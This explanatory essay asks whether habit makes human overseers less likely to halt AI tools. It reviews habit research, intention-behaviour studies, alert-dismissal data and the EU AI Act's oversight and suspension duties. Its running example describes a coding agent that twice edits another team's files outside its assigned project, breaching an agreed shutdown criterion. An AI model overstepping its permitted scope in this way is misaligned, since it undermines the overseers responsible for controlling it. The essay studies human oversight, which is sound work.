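# Does habit make people less willing to halt the AI tools they oversee?

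## What would it mean for habit to keep someone from halting an AI tool?

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an AI tool and steps in when it goes wrong. Overseers often agree in advance on conditions under which the tool must be stopped. But the person applying such a rule may also use the tool all day and approve most of what it proposes. Psychologists have long held that practised behaviour can continue after people change their minds about it, at least for a while and in some settings. If this happens to overseers, months of routine use could make them less likely to stop a tool when an agreed condition is met.

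Suppose a team lead at a software company works every day with a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands by itself but asks permission before some actions. The lead has agreed to suspend the agent if it changes files outside its assigned project twice in one week. On Tuesday it rewrites another team's settings file. On Thursday it does much the same thing, and the lead keeps working with it.

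The lead may have left the agent running because they missed the second breach, lost count, thought it trivial, or meant to suspend the agent and never got round to it. Habit is another possible explanation, and how plausible it is depends on exactly what the lead failed to do.

The lead is an overseer, a person with the authority and duty to monitor an AI tool and stop it. The agreed condition is a shutdown criterion. The lead's resolve to honour it is an intention, meaning what a person has consciously decided to do. The agent's requests for permission are approval prompts.

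### Habit, and two things easily taken for it

A habit is a link between a cue and a response, learned through repetition, that makes the cue prompt the response without a fresh decision. The cue can be any feature of the setting, such as a place, a time or a screen. For the lead, an approval prompt might be the cue for clicking "approve", or sitting down in the morning might be the cue for opening the agent.

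Psychologists disagree on how to define habit. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) note in *What is habit and how can it be used* that researchers have applied the word to the behaviour itself, its automaticity, a tendency to act and the underlying association. They particularly object to "tendency" because it yields the empty prediction that people with a tendency to act will tend to act. They prefer to define habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, but grant that defining it as the association has the same practical implications.

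On their account, doing something often is not enough to make it a habit. A lead who approves forty prompts a day after reading each one may have no habit of approving. A habit also produces only an impulse, which competes with other impulses, and the person acts on whichever is strongest at that moment. An overseer can therefore have a strong habit of approving and still stop the tool.

Habituation differs from habit: it is a weakening reaction to a stimulus that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent shows a yellow banner whenever it touches a shared file. By the third week the lead has stopped noticing the banner, without having learned any response to it. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for hospital software. It separates alert fatigue, in which overload desensitises clinicians to warnings, from habitual dismissal,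 in which the click has become the learned response, though it describes the two as interrelated.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives an illustration, without data, of a radiologist working with software that flags anomalies very accurately. After a hundred scans, the radiologist is mostly agreeing with the software rather than reading the images. The article calls this automation bias, which is the wider tendency to accept computer output too readily. Complacency depends on an expectation about the machine, so if the radiologist learned that the software had begun to miss tumours, checking would probably resume. A habit could in principle survive that news, because it is triggered by a cue and doesn't depend on what the person currently believes.

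Writers on AI oversight do not always distinguish habit from other problems with oversight, and many do not discuss habit at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI degrades the capacities that oversight requires. This claim may seem to be about habit, but the problems the paper says designers should prevent are automation bias, acquiescence, anchoring, complacency, fatigue, overreliance and cognitive overload. An overseer could have all of these problems without having formed a habit.

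### Not noticing, not deciding, not acting

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. An overseer can therefore fail to halt a tool by not noticing that the criterion for halting has been met, by noticing something but never deciding, or by deciding to halt it but not acting.

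In the running example, noticing is harder than it may appear because the criterion is a count of breaches. Thursday's breach looks just like Tuesday's, and nothing on the screen marks it as the second. Habit could make this worse if the lead approves before reading. *Explainable recommendation* argues that habits make people less sensitive to small changes in an AI tool's explanations, so pharmacists used to an AI screening tool may fail to see that an explanation is incomplete. In the experiment behind this argument, participants who had seen pictures of faces many times found it harder to spot later alterations to them. That result is about scrutiny, and applying it to software is an inference. The larger difficulty is that habituation and complacency would both make the lead miss the breach, so a missed breach is not by itself evidence of habit.

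Now suppose the lead does see the change and thinks it odd, but clicks through without asking whether the criterion applies. Habit might contribute here too, because the practised click closes the prompt before the question comes up. But a lead who does ask, and decides that one settings file hardly counts, has reinterpreted the rule or changed their intention. Habit does not explain that decision, even if it is a bad one.

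The remaining case is the lead who has decided to suspend the agent but does not. Habit would be most distinct here, because the lead's behaviour departs from their intention. Preventing this also takes something other than knowledge. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Their examples of lost self-control are fatigue and drunkenness. A practised click made before the overseer acts on a decision would seem to be another, although they do not list it.

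### Three acts of halting

To "halt" an AI tool can mean quite different acts, and they stand in different relations to habit.

The lead can deny a single action. An approval prompt appears, as it has hundreds of times before, but this time the right answer is "deny". The prompt is the usual cue and approving is still an option, so the lead has to replace the usual response. If habit ever interferes with halting, it should do so here, and a slip would be easy to recognise because the lead would have approved an action they meant to refuse.

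The lead can also halt the tool by not opening it, which means withholding a practised response. The lead might decide on Thursday evening to stop using the agent, then open it on Friday before remembering that decision. Gardner and colleagues distinguish habits that start an activity from habits that carry it through, and they argue that even a complicated activity can start habitually. So although programming with an agent takes thought, the lead may still open it out of habit and start thinking only afterwards.

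Two recent papers report habitual use of AI tools, but neither establishes that a cue prompted the use or records whether anyone stopped when a rule required it. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed reported often or very often having thoughts and behaviours indicative of habitual use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. However, the survey items included thinking about the tools during work and planning to use them more, and a plan is an intention rather than a habit. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also described habitual chatbot use as part of dependence on AI, but they meant frequent use of a resource they felt they needed.

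Finally, the lead can interrupt or suspend a running agent, which will keep going if the lead does nothing. This may take several new actions, quite possibly ones the lead has never performed, such as finding the control, ending the session, withdrawing the agent's access, and telling the team. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a halted agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, each of which someone must close.

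Failing to suspend a running agent is thus an omission, and habit explains omissions badly. A habit links a cue to a response, so it explains why a response occurs, but here we need to explain why one doesn't. The lead has not practised "leaving the agent running" in the way they have practised clicking "approve", because the agent keeps running without any action from the lead.

Habit could still explain the delay indirectly. The screen is still full of cues for other practised actions, such as reading the latest edit or typing the next instruction, and on Gardner and colleagues' account, people act on whichever impulse is strongest at that moment. The lead might therefore keep responding to those cues instead of suspending the agent until the afternoon is over. This explanation is coherent and testable. If it is right, the lead should be busy with familiar actions during the delay, and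 should suspend the agent more readily when those cues are absent. The lead may well also lack a practised link between a breach and the act of suspending, but that would explain the failure by the lack of a habit, and it would apply equally to an overseer on the first day in the job.

People also fail to use stop controls when no habit of approving could explain it. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. Two riders had briefly pulled at him, so indifference doesn't fully explain the inaction. He later died. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, after the transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't establish that the campaign made the difference,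 but they do show that a visible hazard and a clearly marked button aren't always enough to get someone to press it.

Even trained professionals often fail to halt when they should. Perez cites a finding from aviation that pilots abort only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require a go-around. Perez classes this as a failure of decision, since the pilots can abort the landing but usually don't. The figure is unusually relevant because it measures halting, but it concerns landings rather than AI tools and doesn't measure habit.

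*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that automation bias is usually divided into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. If nothing prompts the lead to suspend the agent on Thursday, an error of omission describes the lead's inaction at least as well as habit does.

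### Where shutdown criteria come from

Under the definition proposed by Gaube and colleagues, overseers intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The lead's rule is a modest example of an established criterion, which the lead and the company made themselves. For older technologies, the criteria tend to come from outside. According to Perez, technical standards and operating licences fix a chemical plant's shutdown thresholds in advance, and railways write their stopping criteria into rulebooks. For AI agents, he finds that the regulated firm largely decides for itself when a stop is due. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed contain binding stopping requirements.

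The European Union's AI Act is among the more explicit rules, covering all three acts of halting for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention habit.

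The European Commission's *Article 26* text makes using one of those powers a duty for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system presents a risk, even when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI connected with the regulated products in Annex I. An agent that edits ordinary business software would not normally fall into either category, so the lead in the example has only the team's own rule to follow.

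Even for high-risk systems, the law gives no criterion specific enough to apply in everyday work. Perez holds that any rule about stopping must settle what can be interrupted, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The Act, he observes, does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or on what conditions operation may resume. Someone in the organisation has to turn "reason to consider" into a threshold such as "twice in one week", and someone then has to act on it.

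Article 26 says that the people assigned to oversight must have competence, training, authority and support, but not that they must be willing to intervene. Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's capability into authority, relevant skills, willingness, awareness of the situation, and coordination with others who share the task. They explain willingness as tolerance for risk and perceived responsibility, and an overseer could lack it while having all the rest. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly says that workers must be encouraged to intervene as well as competent to do so. These are proposals about what oversight needs. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template on four cases, from hiring to automated insulin delivery, to see whether it helped people document who oversees what, but they did not measure anyone's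 willingness.

Habit may not be a matter of willingness. A lead who fully intends to refuse the next edit outside the project, and feels responsible for refusing it, but clicks "approve" out of habit is not unwilling in the strict sense. Habit would make overseers less likely to halt a tool, but it would make them less willing only in a looser sense, if practice also makes them less ready to consider stopping it.

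### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured overseers' habit strength (how automatically a cue prompts their response) and then recorded whether they acted on a shutdown criterion. Such a study would need only overseers who had agreed to a criterion, a prior measure of their habit strength, an event that met the criterion, and a record of whether and how they halted the tool.

The nearest thing comes from a hospital campus in Singapore and does not involve AI. Wang and colleagues analysed 66,049 alerts that asked physicians to review whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of them. For each physician the researchers computed habit strength from the log, updating it after every alert:

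H(t+1) = H(t) + α × (a(t) − H(t))

Here H is habit strength, which starts at zero, a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit builds. Ten dismissals in a row bring H to about 0.65 if α is 0.1 and to about 0.10 if α is 0.01. The researchers tried both values and one in between. A rise of one standard deviation in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the current alert, depending on α, after adjustment for stable differences between physicians and for how many alerts each had seen. The average response time also fell from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth, and physicians dismissed 13% of all alerts in under a second.

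This is evidence that past dismissal predicts future dismissal. Whether it is evidence of habit is less clear, because H is in effect a weighted average of what the physician did before. A physician who kept dismissing the alert for a good and unchanging reason, such as a colleague being responsible for the catheter, would get the same high score as one who clicked without thinking. The alert also returned every time a physician reopened the record of a patient whose alert nobody had acted on, so the same reason could be counted many times. The speed of the dismissals somewhat supports habit as the explanation, though people can also recognise a familiar box at a glance and deliberately close it. The outcome measured was dismissing a warning, which is similar enough to the lead's click on "approve" to be relevant to denying a single action, but much less relevant to suspending an agent that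 is already running.

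## How do habits form, and when do they outlast a change of mind?

The habit score in the Singapore study is based on an old idea about learning, that each repetition strengthens a habit by a little less than the one before. The same idea explains how a habit could outlast a change of mind. Psychologists disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory.

### How repetition links a cue to a response

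Habits usually begin as decisions. When the team lead first meets an approval prompt, they read it, think about what the agent is about to do, and click "approve" because that seems right. The click lets the work continue, which gives them a reason to click again next time. After many repetitions, seeing the prompt brings the click to mind before the lead has thought about the request. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, describe this as outsourcing control to cues in the setting. The cue may also be the action that usually comes just before, or a person who is usually there. Goals motivate the early repetition, but Wood and Neal hold that a habit, once formed, no longer needs a goal to trigger it.

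The link forms only if the cue and the response recur together. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* compares people who built a habit in a stable context with people whose context varied, and reports that stability made the behaviour more automatic. It is less clear which features of a setting have to stay the same. Phipps, Hagger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Effect of Cue Consistency on the Past Behavior–Habit–Physical Activity Relationship*, surveyed 68 students about exercise. Habit predicted exercise more strongly among students who exercised at a consistent time, in a consistent mood or by doing the same activity. A consistent place, consistent company and a fixed slot in the day's routine made no significant difference, though a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. An approval prompt seems to be an unusually consistent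 cue, since it looks much the same every time and appears at the same point in the work, though applying the exercise findings to software is an inference.

A simple rule captures the build-up:

H(next) = H + α × (1 − H)

In the Singapore formula, if someone makes the response every time the cue appears, each repetition closes a fixed share, α, of the gap between the current habit strength, H, and its maximum of 1. If α is 0.05, the first repetition raises H from 0 to 0.05. H reaches about 0.64 after 20 repetitions, 0.87 after 40, and 0.95 after 60, so the last 20 repetitions add only about 0.08.

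The rule contains no term for what the person wants. If the lead decides that the agent should get no more approvals, H stays where it was, because only what the lead does when the prompt appears can change it. To turn H into a prediction, suppose that habit and intention both contribute to the odds of acting:

log-odds of acting = 3H + 2G

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. G is the person's goal, which is +1 when they intend to act and −1 when they intend not to. This gives the following chances.

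| Habit strength | Chance of acting when the person intends to | Chance of acting when the person intends not to |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | 88% | 12% |
| H = 0.2 | 93% | 20% |
| H = 0.95 | 99% | 70% |

These numbers are illustrative. No study estimated the weights, and the result depends heavily on them. If G had a weight of 4 instead of 2, a person with the strong habit would act against their intention only 24% of the time. The dispute about habit is therefore largely about how much weight intention has.

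In this rough sum, a strong habit and a weak one produce nearly the same behaviour while the lead still wants to approve (99% against 93%). Watching the lead on ordinary days would therefore reveal almost nothing about what they will do when a shutdown criterion is met.

The calculation also shows how a habit could weaken. If the lead refuses a prompt, the full Singapore formula lowers H by 5%, so the chance of approving the next one falls from 70% to 67%. About seven refusals in a row would bring it down to about 50%. This fits Wood and Neal's view that infrequent contrary responses barely change a habit. Refusals prompted by a shutdown criterion are likely to be infrequent, so they would do little to weaken the habit of approving.

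### How long real habits take

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known study to track habits as they form, *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students, to choose a healthy behaviour they did not already do and tie it to a once-daily event, for example by eating fruit with lunch. For 84 days the volunteers reported whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42.

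The researchers fitted each person's ratings with a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, which is the continuous version of the rule above. Among the 39 people whose ratings it fitted well, the median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer time is an extrapolation. The median rate was 0.042 a day, close to the illustrative α of 0.05, but individual rates ranged from 0.010 to 0.170.

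The 66-day figure therefore describes fewer than half of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Eight people's ratings did not rise at all, and several others' seemed to climb in a straight line. The people whose ratings fitted the curve poorly had mostly performed the behaviour less often. Missing a single day made little difference, as ratings dipped by 0.29 points and then recovered. Ratings levelled off after a median of 91 days for exercise, 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

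Later research has widened the range of times a habit takes to form more than it has changed the typical time. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants, but only four of the studies reported how long a habit took to form. One of these, on healthy eating, found a median of 59 days and a range from 4 to 335, but only 23% of its participants reached the threshold the researchers had set. In another, daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become habitual when done in the morning and 154 when done in the evening. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias. People also differ greatly in how automatic a repeated behaviour becomes. In *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying*, differences between people accounted for 78% of the variation in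 automaticity.

These figures may not apply to an overseer, who can repeat an action many times a day. For a lead who approves forty prompts a day, the rule would put H at 0.95 by the middle of the second day, after sixty repetitions. But Lally and colleagues' volunteers acted once a day, and the researchers fitted their curves to days because they lacked a complete count of repetitions, so we can't tell from their data whether forty approvals in an afternoon build as much habit as forty days of eating fruit with lunch. Alert dismissals in Singapore sped up, which suggests that something changes within a few dozen exposures, though people also get faster at things they do deliberately.

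These studies are also an imperfect guide to overseers because they relied on people's reports of how automatic a behaviour felt, and those people wanted to perform it throughout. Lally and colleagues note that their scale can't separate habit from a flexible kind of automaticity that still serves a goal, so a behaviour that feels automatic could stop as soon as it no longer serves that goal.

### Stale popcorn

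To test whether a habit outlasts the reason for it, researchers have to remove the reason. In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) did this by giving people at a campus cinema a free box of popcorn that had been popped either an hour or a week earlier. They weighed what was left after fifteen minutes of film trailers, and measured habit strength by asking how often each person usually ate popcorn at the cinema.

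Everyone, including habitual eaters, disliked the stale popcorn. People with weak habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. People with strong habits ate around 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale. They ate about 10 points less of the stale popcorn, but that difference is too small for this sample to distinguish from none.

The researchers then gave the same popcorn to sixty other people, who watched music videos in a campus meeting room. There, people with strong cinema habits ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Away from the cinema, they seem to have gone back to eating according to taste.

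In a second experiment, everyone was in the cinema, but the popcorn boxes had handles that made people hold the box in an assigned hand and eat with the other. Habitual eaters who ate with their usual hand ate no less stale popcorn than fresh. Those who ate with the other hand ate about 13 points less stale popcorn than fresh, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The pattern is striking, but the statistical evidence for it is not very secure. Both results depend on a three-way interaction between habit, freshness and a third factor, which was the setting in the first experiment (p = 0.043) and the hand used in the second (p = 0.029). When the researchers controlled for how much each person liked the popcorn, the p-values rose to 0.07 and 0.13. Neal and colleagues suggest that the second experiment, with 89 people, had too little statistical power for that analysis. They may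 well be right, but low power is also a reason to be cautious about the original result. The researchers also measured existing habits rather than creating them, so habitual eaters may have differed from the others in other ways.

De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, suggests that people who always eat popcorn at the cinema may feel that the outing is incomplete without it. Stale popcorn would then still serve a goal for them, because taste was never their only goal. More generally, he argues that when a behaviour persists after its outcome loses value, this does not prove that the behaviour has no goal. The researchers may have devalued the wrong outcome, devalued it too little, or tested too few people to see the effect. The same applies to outcome devaluation in the laboratory, which is a more controlled version of the popcorn test.

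One of Neal and colleagues' findings lends his reading some support. When asked to describe what they were doing, habitual eaters leaned towards abstract descriptions, and one of those on offer was "part of the movie experience". The reading also explains why the same sort of people became choosy in a meeting room, where there was no outing to complete. It is less able to explain why eating with the non-dominant hand seems to have restored people's sensitivity to taste, since a film with popcorn is presumably just as complete whichever hand they use. Eating awkwardly might make people notice the popcorn more, but Neal and colleagues found no evidence of this. They tested memory for the trailers, assuming that anyone attending to the popcorn would remember less of the film, and the hand people used made no difference.

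De Houwer does not claim that his explanation is correct. He says that if further studies fail to support it, researchers should accept that the eating was habitual rather than keep proposing other hidden goals. Defenders of the habit account believe that such evidence already exists. Neal and colleagues cite an experiment that showed habitual runners words too briefly for them to notice. Words for the places where they ran brought running to mind, while words for their own goals did not. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing instead of the intended one, and concluded that cues activate habitual responses regardless of goals. However, the runners' experiment measured whether people thought of running, not whether they went for a run.

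The disagreement affects which remedy would work for an overseer. If the lead keeps approving because the prompt triggers the click, the remedy is to change the prompt or the click. But if the lead does so because a day's work feels incomplete without the agent, the approvals serve a goal, which a new button will not remove.

The popcorn experiments also differ from the lead's situation in a way that neither side stresses. They measured continued eating by people who no longer liked the food. Nobody had agreed to stop, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone meant to. So the experiments tested whether habit persists despite a changed evaluation, which is easier for habit to override than a firm intention.

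### When intentions change, how much does behaviour follow?

Some experiments test this more directly by changing people's intentions and then measuring their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 of them, each of which randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) summarises the result as an average shift of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions and 0.36 in behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

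When intentions change, behaviour changes too, but by less. Experiments that shifted intentions more also tended to shift behaviour more. Later reviews of narrower fields report effects in the same direction but of different sizes. According to Conner and Norman, 11 experiments on physical activity had an effect size of 0.45 on intentions and only 0.15 on behaviour, while 25 on exercise or healthy eating had effect sizes of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour.

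The shortfall is often called the intention-behaviour gap. Habit is a plausible cause, but these averages do not establish it as the cause. People also fail to act on an intention because the action is hard, because it conflicts with something else they want, or because the intention has faded by the time it is needed. Fading seems to matter a good deal. Conner and Norman report a study in which intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions had not. A lead who agreed to a shutdown criterion in March may no longer intend to apply it in September, in which case there is no intention for habit to override.

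Conner and Norman's review also reports two results that bear on halting, though both come from experiments that changed attitudes rather than intentions. Changing attitudes had more effect when the aim was to get people to do more of something than to do less of it. It also had less effect on preventive behaviours that people perform often, such as eating well, than on occasional ones such as cancer screening. An overseer who stops using a daily tool is doing less of something frequent, so both results suggest that a change of attitude would have less effect there. Habit would explain these results, but they are weak evidence for it, because giving something up every day would be harder than attending one appointment even without habit.

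### Does a strong habit make intentions count for less?

Habit researchers usually claim that the stronger a habit is, the less well intentions predict behaviour. They call this the habit-intention interaction, and for some years the evidence for it looked good. An earlier review of research on diet and exercise found the predicted interaction in eight of nine tests.

Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015), in *Do habits always override intentions?*, argue that most such tests were poorly suited to the question because they measured a habit and an intention for the same action, such as driving to work. People form habits by repeatedly doing what they intend, so the two usually agree, and the samples included few people whose habits and intentions conflicted. The analyses then treated a weak intention to do something as an intention not to do it. But a lead's weak intention to approve the agent's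 next edit outside the project is different from a resolve to refuse it.

Few studies set a habit against an opposing intention. Whittle, Nash and colleagues (2024), in *The inclusion of habits in the stage model of self-regulated behavior change*, report that a systematic review of 52 studies found only five that did, four of which found no interaction between habit and intention. In the fifth, people who intended to take public transport were less likely to follow through if they had a strong habit of driving. In Whittle and colleagues' own survey of British meat-eaters, people with a stronger habit of eating red meat were no less likely to intend to cut down, but they were less likely to be doing so. Because the survey took place at a single time, the weaker habit among people who had cut down may be a result of the change rather than a cause.

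In one of the direct tests of whether habit overrides intention, Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan asked 239 adults how automatically they ate unhealthy snacks and how firmly they intended to avoid them, then asked two weeks later what they had eaten. People with stronger habits ate more and those with firmer intentions ate less, with effects of similar, modest size (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and −0.17). The strength of the habit did not significantly change the effect of the intention, so people with strong snacking habits could still act on an intention to avoid snacks.

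This counts against the claim that habit cancels intention, but it does not show that habit is harmless to someone who has changed their mind. The illustrative formula also has no interaction between G and H, so switching G from +1 to −1 lowers the log-odds by 4 whatever the value of H. Yet after the switch, the person with the strong habit still acts 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the person with the weak habit. For an overseer, the important question is whether habit makes people more likely to act even when they intend not to. The snacking study suggests that it does, although some people may simply like snacks more, which could raise both their habit scores and their intake.

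Some of the earlier evidence may also be a statistical artefact. In *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*, Rebar, Rhodes and Gardner (2019) simulated exercise data with realistic correlations between habit, intention and behaviour, and realistic distributions: most people intend to exercise, many who intend to do not, and hardly anyone exercises without intending to. Standard analyses assume a straight-line relationship between intention and behaviour, which such data violate. In the simulation, intention predicted behaviour about twice as steeply among people with weak habits as among everyone else (1.14 against roughly 0.57), which a researcher could easily read as habit overriding intention.

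The simulation shows that the published pattern could arise without any overriding, but not that it did. Its estimates of the interaction were very unstable, and a similar pattern appeared even in a version where the three variables were meant to be unrelated, which suggests that the simulated results were partly due to chance in samples of 100.

These questionnaire studies also could not have detected occasional slips, because they add up behaviour over days or weeks, as Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan acknowledge of their own study. A person might resist a habit nineteen times and slip on the twentieth, and a fortnight's total would make that look like success. For snacking it more or less is, but for an overseer whose shutdown criterion is met twice a year, one slip means missing half of the year's required shutdowns.

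### Habits with software

Information systems researchers were studying habit well before AI agents arrived. *How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intention* (Limayem, Hirt and Cheung, 2007) examined voluntary use of the web and found that intention predicted continued use less well among people with stronger habits of using it. This is the habit-intention interaction again, in a setting closer to the lead's. The same objection applies, because the habit and the intention both favoured using the web. The study did not test whether people who had decided to stop were able to.

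*Shackled to the Status Quo* (Polites and Karahanna, 2012) examines why people resist replacing a system they already use. It argues that habitual use contributes to inertia, along with the perceived burden of switching and the effort already invested. Inertia then makes the new system seem harder to use and less advantageous, so people are less inclined to adopt it. Habit here affects the intention itself, rather than triggering a click on cue, so the person never decides to change and no conflict arises. If something similar happens to overseers, months of routine use could lead them to judge a breach less serious, or the alternative to the tool less workable, before they consult the criterion. However, the study measured people's views of a replacement, and an overseer may have to halt a tool that has none.

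The third study concerns actions that people take without weighing their consequences. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of Misinformation Is Habitual, Not Just Lazy or Biased*, studied how 2,476 people shared news on social media. The 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news that participants shared. People who share a great deal will also share more falsehoods, so that figure alone proves little. Stronger evidence is that habitual users also shared material that challenged their own political beliefs, which is hard to explain if they were choosing items to suit their views. They might have been seeking attention instead, and De Houwer would surely want that goal ruled out first.

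Sharing a headline is more like approving an agent's action than eating popcorn is. Both take a single click in a familiar layout, and the content that should decide the click changes each time while the button stays the same. But the headline result is about scrutiny, and these users had no duty to check and no rule telling them when to stop.

### Slips and temptations

In their 2024 review, Gardner and colleagues conclude that habit can override intention on particular occasions, but they find no compelling evidence that it does so persistently over the long term. Habit predicts behaviour better when people are tired or distracted, but when they can restrain themselves, an opposing intention predicts it better than habit does.

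A habit is also easier to interrupt when the action has several steps. A smoker trying to quit can stop before reaching for the packet or before lighting up, whereas someone pressing a key in a laboratory task has only the instant before the press. Gardner and colleagues therefore doubt that failures to override habits in the laboratory carry over to everyday life, where most actions leave more room for second thoughts. Their argument is fair for smoking and snacking, but clicking "approve" is about as close to a laboratory key-press as ordinary work gets. The argument therefore applies less to an overseer denying a single action than to one deciding whether to open the tool at all.

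Another way to tell habit from other causes of behaviour is to see whether people stop once they notice what they are doing. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, compare a driver who absent-mindedly heads for a former workplace with a smoker who has relapsed and is on the way to buy cigarettes. The driver turns round without a struggle on noticing the mistake, but the smoker notices and keeps going. They argue that most of what people call bad habits resemble the smoker's, because both an immediate reward and an automatic response sustain them. As evidence, they cite programmes that pay smokers a small daily sum for not smoking. More people abstain when paid, which suggests that smoking still responds to its consequences.

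This gives a fairly simple test for the lead who gives up the agent on Thursday but opens it on Friday. If they notice they have opened it and close it, habit is a good explanation and the harm is probably small. If they notice and carry on because a deadline is near and the agent is fast, they are giving in to temptation or have changed their mind again. Automaticity may still have contributed, since Wang and Monterosso suggest that a familiar cue brings the usual option to mind first, and that people often consider no other.

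A slip can also lead to a deliberate choice. Gardner and colleagues describe dieters who snack once out of habit, conclude that they have already broken their rule, and give up on the diet. An overseer who approves one forbidden edit out of habit might likewise conclude that the criterion has lapsed or was never serious, and then choose to leave the agent running, a decision that habit would not explain.

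## Can people hold back a practised response in laboratory tests?

Slips are hard to identify in daily life because an observer usually has to guess what the person meant to do. In a laboratory, researchers can train people to make a response, tell them it is now wrong, and count how often they make it anyway. In most of these tests, people are good at holding back the old response. They do worse when they have to respond within about half a second and the right response is a different action rather than no action.

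### A lever press for unwanted food

The classic test of habit is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, but no pellets arrive. If they did, the rat could discover that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and would stop for that reason.

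A rat can adjust immediately only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, which suggests that the lever or the chamber now prompts the press regardless of the food's value. Researchers therefore treat continued responding for a worthless result as the mark of habit.

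Persistence shows that the value of the result did not guide the action, but either a strong habit or weak deliberate control would produce it. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in this test can't separate the two. The rat evidence is also less clear than summaries suggest. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry, and some were then tested when full. Of these, moderately trained rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets when full before the test. Extensively trained rats were unaffected by that experience, which looks like habit, but in a second experiment the difference depended on how often rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not on how much they had practised pressing.

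### Five attempts to create a habit

When de Wit and colleagues published their work, only one experiment had reproduced in people the pattern seen in rats. Its participants pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by extra training.

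In two of the experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock or an unpleasant noise. The researchers then disconnected one electrode or removed one earphone, so one pedal no longer served any purpose. Responses to the now harmless signal fell by 74% in the shock experiment and 79% in the noise experiment, while responses to the other signal barely changed. People who had practised with each noise signal 96 times were no worse at stopping than those who had practised 4 times.

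The third experiment used a pretend stock-market crash that made some coins worthless. Its 43 participants had seen some cues 160 times and others 32 times. They slipped equally often on both, even though each cue stayed on the screen for only a second.

The last two experiments repeated the snack study with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the three-day group pressed the keys 11,407 times on average, compared with 2,105 for the one-day group, but both groups cut back to a similar degree on pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. In a fast final round, with each cue on screen for 0.8 seconds, the Amsterdam participants pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the one they had eaten their fill of.

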